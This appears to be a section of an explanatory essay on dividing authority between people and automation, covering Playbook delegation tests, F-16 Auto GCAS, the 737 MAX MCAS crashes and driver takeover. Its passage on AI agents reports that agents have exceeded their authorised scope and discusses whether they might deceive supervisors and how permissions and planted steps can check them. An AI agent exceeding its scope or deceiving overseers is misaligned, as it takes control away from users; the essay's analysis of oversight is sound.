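Designers can build some of the background rules into the system. Refineries and nuclear plants have fail-safe behaviours that apply whatever the controller commands, and some uncrewed aircraft return to a set point if they lose the control signal. Miller wants planners to also flag instructions that conflict with such rules, for example by warning a pilot that a play will bring an aircraft down to its minimum fuel. The operator still has to know which rules the designers included. If she assumes that every aircraft avoids schools and this one has no such rule, her trust is misplaced, and her explicit instructions cannot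 reveal the mistake.

This problem arose on the *Royal Majesty*, whose officers had in effect delegated the task of following a programmed track to the autopilot. The unstated rule was that the ship's positions should come from satellites, or that someone should tell the officers if they did not. The autopilot followed the explicit instruction all the way to the shoal.

Miller holds that a subordinate is not responsible for detecting harmful or badly expressed instructions, though doing so may be helpful. This is a reasonable basis for deciding whether the machine deserves trust but a poor one for deciding what to build, because a ship that runs aground is damaged just as badly when the instruction was at fault.

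### Tests of play-calling

As of 2002, Miller and colleagues had not tested Playbook with users. The first substantial evidence came from RoboFlag, a computer game in which people supervised up to eight robots and tried to capture the flag of an opposing team of the same size. *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005) reports three experiments with a simple form of Playbook.

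In the first experiment, the opponent switched unpredictably between attack and defence, and people with the delegation interface won more often and finished sooner. In the second, people did best when they could use both plays and manual waypoints, though they reported a slightly higher workload. The third compared eight interfaces, which differed in how broad a task people could delegate and whether a play could apply to one robot or several. The flexible interfaces gave better results with four robots, but that advantage disappeared with eight robots.

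The effort of choosing may explain the last result, as it seems to have done for the students who pressed a space bar to get help with tracking. Suppose each robot needs a new instruction every 30 seconds, and the operator takes four seconds to decide whether to use a play or waypoints. With four robots, she would spend 16 of every 30 seconds on these decisions, and with eight she would need 32. Flexibility would then help only up to a certain number of robots, and beyond that the operator would need plays that command several at once.

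In a later experiment, reported in *Multi-Operator Multi-UAV (MOMU) Control* (Fern, Draper and colleagues, 2018), six pairs of friends or co-workers shared a pool of simulated aircraft. All were men who played video games for at least ten hours a week. Each pair searched two neighbouring areas for important targets, tracked military vehicles, marked civilian ones and answered chat messages. They used fully manual control, tools for managing the cameras, or plays that automated both the cameras and the flying.

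Plays gave higher accuracy than the other two methods, and the highest overall score when the researchers weighted the tasks by priority. The participants were twelve young gamers with no experience of flying or operating drones, so the results don't show how well professionals would do. The plays also automated more of the work than the camera tools did, so people might have done equally well if the same automation had started by itself. Measuring the value of delegation alone would require comparing two equally capable systems, one that waits for the operator's call and one that doesn't.

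### When no play fits

Designers write plays for situations they expect, but Playbook's developers have also tested tasks for which no play existed or the available ones fitted badly. They were concerned that operators used to calling plays might become complacent, lose practice at manual control or follow a play that didn't suit the situation. Fern and colleagues list this work among several studies in which Playbook improved performance or workload compared with manual control or automation of one aircraft at a time. But results can improve on average and still be poor when no play fits the task.

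A play might fit 95% of missions and save the operator a minute on each. On the other 5%, she might be out of practice and take five minutes longer than an operator who always works by hand. Plays would still save her 42 seconds per mission on average, but the delays would all fall on missions the designers did not foresee, some of which would be emergencies. The lumberjack effect is similar, in that more automation improves routine performance but makes performance worse when the automation fails.

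A play that almost fits a task may be more dangerous than no play at all, because the operator may call it without noticing the mismatch, whereas with no play she would know at once that she had to do something else. The planner will report no conflict unless the task model contains the fact that makes the play unsuitable. The second RoboFlag experiment gives some support for keeping manual control available alongside the plays, which would also let operators stay in practice.

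### Approval before or override after

The breadth of a delegated task is separate from the authority that goes with it. The ten-level scale of automation mostly describes authority, and Miller's 2005 paper adds two dimensions, the task's level in the hierarchy and the resources the machine may use. A travel assistant who may spend $5,000 without asking has more autonomy than one with the same job who needs permission to spend more than $100.

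Miller distinguishes several degrees of authority. A machine with full authority need not report anything, while others must inform the operator, accept an override, or wait for approval. Machines with less authority may only recommend a course of action or comment on the operator's own plan. Authority can differ between parts of one play. In the bridge survey, the operator might approve the choice of aircraft, let it find its own route, and decide herself whether to take the photograph.

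*Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that divides authority in this way for a fleet of uncrewed surface vessels. The researchers first drew up two schemes. In one, the automation proposed tasks for a person to choose from. In the other, it generated and carried out tasks itself, and a person could override them afterwards. Two naval experts tried both schemes under increasing time pressure and had no clear favourite. The researchers then combined the schemes, so that safety-critical actions needed approval while routine manoeuvres went ahead and could be overridden later. Two more experts reviewed the combined scheme, and the evaluations supported mixing levels of automation.

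Four expert opinions are a reason to test the design, which van Tuijn and colleagues describe as a concept. The approval rule needs changing before any test. It lets a safety-critical action proceed either when the operator approves it or when a visible countdown runs out, so an operator who is too busy to look at the screen would "approve" the most serious actions by doing nothing. An action that escalates a conflict should proceed only if the operator explicitly approves it.

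### AI agents

Users of AI agents built on language models face the same choice. An agent asked to fix a program may spend an hour reading and changing files and running commands. Its user can approve each step or let it run and interrupt when something looks wrong.

Suppose a job takes 200 steps, of which 20 can't be undone. Approving every step at five seconds each takes almost 17 minutes, and by the hundredth request the user may be clicking without reading. If she approves only the 20 irreversible steps, she can spend 15 seconds on each, three times as long, and finish in five minutes. For the other 180, being able to interrupt the system is enough if she checks the work before relying on it, but she couldn't interrupt a command that deletes a database in less than a second.

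An experienced user who approves fewer steps may have moved her attention from individual steps to the direction of the work rather than become careless, and she may interrupt more often as a result. An evaluator cannot distinguish her from someone who has stopped looking just by counting approvals. To do that, the evaluator would have to plant some harmful steps and record how many each user stops, and how soon.

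Agents also depend more on unstated rules than Playbook does. Playbook's planner can only combine methods from its task model, so it cannot invent a new way of reaching the bridge. An agent that takes instructions in ordinary language is not restricted to a fixed set of methods. If a user tells it to "free some space on this disk", it has to judge which files matter. A user who forgets to mention the backups is relying on an understanding that the agent may not share.

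Miller wrote in 2014 that machines, "to date at least", never tried to make a supervisor believe they were following instructions while they pursued other ends. In 2026, developers reported that AI agents had exceeded their authorised scope. These reports make Miller's assumption much less safe, although an agent can exceed its scope without trying to deceive anyone.

A limit on an agent is most reliable when it doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation. A user can instruct an agent not to delete the backups, or give it an account without permission to delete them. The permission limit holds even if the agent misreads the instruction, so long as the agent cannot obtain wider permissions. The user can also test this limit before the work begins by trying to delete a backup from that account.

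## Machines that take control and hand it back

Aircraft designers sometimes let the machine overrule the pilot, instead of using permissions to limit what the machine may do. If a modern F-16 fighter is about to hit the ground, it will pull up without the pilot's approval.

Acting without consent is easiest to defend when the person can't respond in time and a wrong intervention would do much less harm than a missed one. An unconscious pilot clearly can't respond. A brief climb usually meets the second condition, because an unnecessary climb may spoil an attack run, while failing to make a necessary one kills the pilot. Under Horvitz's rule, the threshold for acting is therefore low.

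### The F-16's last-moment recovery

Most F-16 pilots who die in accidents fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground. Some lose consciousness in a hard turn, and others become disoriented or concentrate too long on a target. Engineers first fitted six different warning systems to the F-16, but the accident rate did not change, a programme manager told Air & Space Forces Magazine. Pilots ignored or switched off systems that warned too early, and no warning could help a pilot who had passed out.

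The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, entered service in 2014 after three decades of development. Niedober, Ho and colleagues (2014), in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, describe how it works:

1. The navigation equipment locates the aircraft over a stored digital map of the terrain.
2. The computer projects the aircraft's path over the map.
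3. It builds a profile of the nearby ground from the aircraft's position and current manoeuvre.
4. It compares the path with the profile, allowing for the height a recovery would need and for errors in the map and sensors. It does nothing while a later recovery would still be safe.
5. At the last moment, the autopilot rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, or five times the force of gravity. It returns control to the pilot once the danger has passed.

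In *Point of Recovery*, Shapiro describes a student who blacked out in a turn of more than 8 g. His jet fell from over three miles to below 4,400 feet within seconds, while his instructor radioed him to recover. He was less than four seconds from impact when the aircraft rolled upright and climbed. The instructor could not tell whether the student or the system had recovered the jet until they watched the recording after the flight.

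In the final test programme, the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure. Test crews chose the conditions, so these recoveries were not a random sample of real emergencies. Even a random sample of that size would show only, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 1 recovery in 560 fails. The saves in service are therefore important additional evidence.

The US Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives an official count of 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots, a count the head of the company's Israeli branch repeated in December 2026, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The laboratory's page is undated, so the difference may be a single later save. After the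 fourth save, the Air Force expected the system to save ten lives over the F-16's remaining service. The US Navy now also plans to install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

### Why avoiding collisions comes third

The collision-avoidance system's designers ranked three requirements: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. The order determines which requirement takes priority when they conflict, so avoiding collisions, the system's main purpose, gives way to the other two.

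"Do no harm" means that the system must not put the aircraft out of control or in a more dangerous position. *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, the FAA VAIL Project's guide to open-source versions of the technology, gives the example of doubtful readings from the sensors that measure the aircraft's orientation. A recovery based on a wrong reading could fly the aircraft into the ground, so the system disables itself, which leaves the pilot no worse off than in an aircraft without it.

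"Do not impede" comes second because pilots can switch the system off. Suppose one version prevents 98% of collisions when it is on, but its early recoveries annoy a tenth of pilots so much that they turn it off. It would prevent about 88% overall. A version that waits longer and prevents 92% would save more pilots if everyone left it on.

To find out how early an automatic recovery could start without being a nuisance, the designers had pilots fly towards terrain and pull up at the limit of their comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they meant to. Earlier projects had judged nuisance by height above the ground, but these tests showed that time was a better measure. Pilots accepted a recovery that started up to 1.5 seconds before the last moment when it could still clear the ground.

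Every error in the map, the sensors and the prediction of the recovery had to fit within those 1.5 seconds. In a dive losing 200 metres of height a second, 1.5 seconds is a margin of 300 metres. If the errors had required a two-second margin, the designers would have had to choose between annoying pilots and sometimes pulling up too late.

The short margin depends on the fighter's ability to climb steeply. Airliners and light aircraft climb less well, so a version for them must also evaluate left and right turns and start whichever manoeuvre avoids the terrain.

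### What test pilots said about trusting it

Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) surveyed and interviewed 15 Air Force test pilots for *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*. The pilots' trust depended mainly on the system avoiding false alarms. They became much more willing to accept the system once they no longer feared that it would interfere.

They also trusted it because they had seen it work reliably in tests and because its wings-level pull-up was the manoeuvre they had learned to fly themselves. Two arrows on the head-up display helped them anticipate a recovery by moving together and meeting as it approached.

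In a related survey, 65% of the test pilots and 80% of the engineers said the highest level of automation they would be comfortable with for this system was level seven of ten, at which the system acts without asking and then reports. This suggests that pilots do not object to losing control if it happens rarely, briefly and for a good reason.

The interviews are consistent with the experiments on false alarms, but they can't show how much each influence contributed. Test pilots had also watched many recoveries, while a squadron pilot may go years without seeing one and have to rely on what colleagues say.

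Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots could trust the system too much. A pilot who expects the aircraft to save him might fly more aggressively, and the arrows could help him do so by showing how close he is to the limit. He could then lose some of the safety the system was meant to add, because its designers assumed pilots would fly as they had before.

### The 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX also had a function that acted without the pilots' consent. The aircraft's larger engines, mounted further forward, changed how it handled at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, compensated by moving the horizontal tail to push the nose down.

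On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee reported in 2019 that a miscalibrated sensor had read the angle of attack about 21 degrees too high. This caused MCAS, an automated flight-control function, to push the nose down repeatedly. The captain countered it more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer, who did not counter it enough.

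The investigators found faults both in what the function had the power to do and in what people knew about it.

| What went wrong | Authority or communication |
|---|---|
| A bad reading from one sensor could activate MCAS. | Authority |
| MCAS could move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time and start again five seconds after the pilot stopped correcting it. | Authority |
| Pulling back on the control column did not interrupt MCAS, although it interrupted other automatic nose-down trim. | Authority |
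| The flight manuals and training did not explain MCAS to pilots. | Communication |
| An alert for disagreement between the two angle-of-attack sensors did not work on this aircraft. | Communication |
| The previous crew had the same fault but left important details out of the maintenance log. | Communication |

The previous crew, helped by a third pilot in the cockpit, survived by using two switches that cut electrical power to the tail's trim motor. If they had written down what they did, the next crew would have had a much better chance of understanding the problem.

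Better communication did not prevent the second crash. Boeing and the US regulator had already told airlines how to respond to the fault when an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed shortly after take-off on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. The crew used the cut-off switches, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they couldn't turn the tail's trim wheel by hand. They restored electrical power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

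In its 2022 final report, Ethiopia's Accident Investigation Bureau blamed the repeated MCAS commands for the crash. The NTSB agreed that they were a cause, but objected that the report did not adequately address the crew's performance, including their failure to manage the aircraft's speed. Both agencies can be right, and a designer who relies on the crew to stop a wrong intervention has to consider how well crews will perform with several alarms sounding at once.

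MCAS failed the second condition for acting without consent. A missed activation would have left the pilot with an aircraft that handled differently near a stall, but a false activation could drive the aircraft into the ground. MCAS therefore needed much stronger evidence before acting than one sensor could provide. Auto GCAS, by contrast, disables itself when it can't verify essential data.

Boeing later corrected both kinds of fault. The revised MCAS compares two sensors and acts only once each time the angle of attack gets too high, and pilots can overcome it with the control column alone. Boeing also fixed the alert that tells pilots when the sensors disagree, and regulators required new pilot training that covered MCAS.

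### Handing control back to a driver

Automation can also return control unexpectedly. On Air France flight 447 in 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic. A pilot took the controls and pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. It hit the sea a little over four minutes later, killing 228 people. Although the crew had regained manual control within seconds, France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, found in 2012 that they never understood that the aircraft had stalled.

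Drivers face the same problem when an automated car asks them to take over. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. Drivers took longer if they were holding a device or looking away from the road. They reacted faster when the situation was urgent, so a short takeover time may mean that the driver had no choice rather than that they were ready to drive.

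The average also doesn't show how long the slowest drivers take. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017), 26 drivers resumed control in a simulator without an emergency, in times ranging from about 2 to 26 seconds. A designer who allowed only 2.7 seconds, in which a car at 120 km/h travels about 90 metres, would leave many drivers without enough time.

Vogelpohl and colleagues found that most of the heavily distracted drivers switched off the automation within seven or eight seconds, but took 12 to 15 seconds to first look at the mirror and the speedometer. In a simulator study by Merat and colleagues (2014), drivers took 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after taking back control. A car that treats hands on the wheel as proof of readiness could therefore hand over to a driver who doesn't yet know what is in the next lane.

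UN Regulation 157, which covers cars that drive themselves in some motorway conditions, usually gives the driver at least ten seconds to respond before the car starts a manoeuvre to reduce the risk, such as slowing to a stop. Ten seconds is enough for the average driver to take the wheel, but a distracted one may still not have checked the mirrors. The car can reduce this risk by continuing to steer and brake until the driver does more than grip the wheel, for instance by looking at the road and mirrors. Neither the extra time nor the continued control helps if the car has not detected the hazard, as in the crashes of Ford's hands-free cars.

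### Sharing the wheel

Haptic shared control avoids a sudden handover by letting the person and the machine act on the same control together. A motor turns the steering wheel gently towards the path the computer has chosen, and the driver can feel this and follow or resist. In its simplest form, the motor applies a torque:

$$T = K(\theta^* - \theta)$$

Here θ is the wheel's current angle, θ* is the angle the computer has calculated, and K is the strength of the guidance. Suppose a driver avoiding a pothole wants to hold the wheel 10 degrees away from the computer's angle. If K is 0.2 newton-metres per degree, she has to resist 2 newton-metres, which is easy. If K is 1, she has to resist 10, and a tired driver may give way.

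Griffiths and Gillespie (2005), in *Sharing Control Between Humans and Automation Using Haptic Interface*, tested such a wheel in a driving simulator. The wheel improved lane keeping by at least 30% and reduced drivers' need to look at the road by 29%. Needing to look at the road less is useful if drivers check their mirrors instead, but it could also encourage them to look at a phone.

The driver keeps a hand on the wheel throughout, so she doesn't have to find it again in an emergency. She can also feel what the computer is about to do without reading a display. But she can't tell from the force alone why the computer is steering. A tug to the left may mean that it has detected a lorry on the right or mistaken a crack for a lane marking, and she has to decide which before she knows whether to resist.

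Drivers can come to depend on steering guidance. Petermeijer and colleagues (2015) compared continuous guidance with guidance that acted only when the car strayed too far from the centre of the lane. Continuous guidance kept cars closer to the centre, but drivers steered worse for a time after it stopped. Sharing the wheel makes a handover less abrupt, but the handover still requires preparation.

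### Who has the final say

Airliner designers have disagreed for decades about whether pilots should be able to exceed the aircraft's safe limits. In normal operation, an Airbus A320's computers prevent the pilot from banking beyond 67 degrees, pulling more than 2.5 g or raising the nose far enough to stall. On a Boeing 777, the controls become harder to move near a limit, but a pilot who applies enough force can exceed it.

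Supporters of the pilot's final authority argue that designers can't foresee every emergency. In 1985 the crew of a China Airlines 747 lost control over the Pacific and pulled about 5 g while recovering. They landed the damaged aircraft with everyone alive. A limit of 2.5 g might have prevented the recovery. Defenders of limits can reply that such protection might also have prevented the loss of control.

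A limit also depends on the accuracy of its data. In 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on a Lufthansa A321 froze at the same reading. The computers accepted the two that agreed and rejected the correct third one, then lowered the nose to prevent a stall that wasn't happening. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the captain stopped the descent by holding the stick back. Adding sensors to MCAS would not have protected it against several sensors failing in the same way.

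The case for limits is that pilots also make fatal mistakes. In 2001 the first officer of an American Airlines A300 swung the rudder from side to side after the plane flew into another aircraft's wake. The forces broke off the tail fin, and 265 people died. The NTSB blamed his unnecessary and excessive use of the rudder, as well as the sensitivity of the rudder controls and the airline's training. A limit on rapid rudder reversals might have saved the aircraft with little effect on normal flying.

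The F-16's designers initially sided with the pilots in this dispute, and their early system let the pilot override a recovery at any time by moving the stick. Tests showed that a 0.3-second override could make the aircraft lose hundreds of feet of height, according to NLR's *Increasing implementation of Auto Ground Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto-GCAS on civilian airliners)*. A disoriented pilot could easily move the stick that briefly without meaning to override the recovery.

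The designers therefore blocked the pilot from rolling or turning the aircraft during a recovery, but let him pull up harder. He can still cancel the recovery with a switch on the stick or by pushing the stick forward with 19 pounds of force. This keeps the final decision with the pilot while making it much harder to override the system by accident. The arrangement suits a manoeuvre that lasts a few seconds. The main remaining danger is that a disoriented pilot will cancel the recovery deliberately.

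An override also has to work in the conditions where a pilot would need it. The 737 MAX crews had switches that could stop MCAS, but the Lion Air crew did not identify the fault in time to use them, and the Ethiopian crew used them but then could not move the trim wheel. Before giving a machine authority to act alone, its designers should test whether ordinary crews, without advance notice, can recognise a wrong intervention, stop it and fly on by hand.
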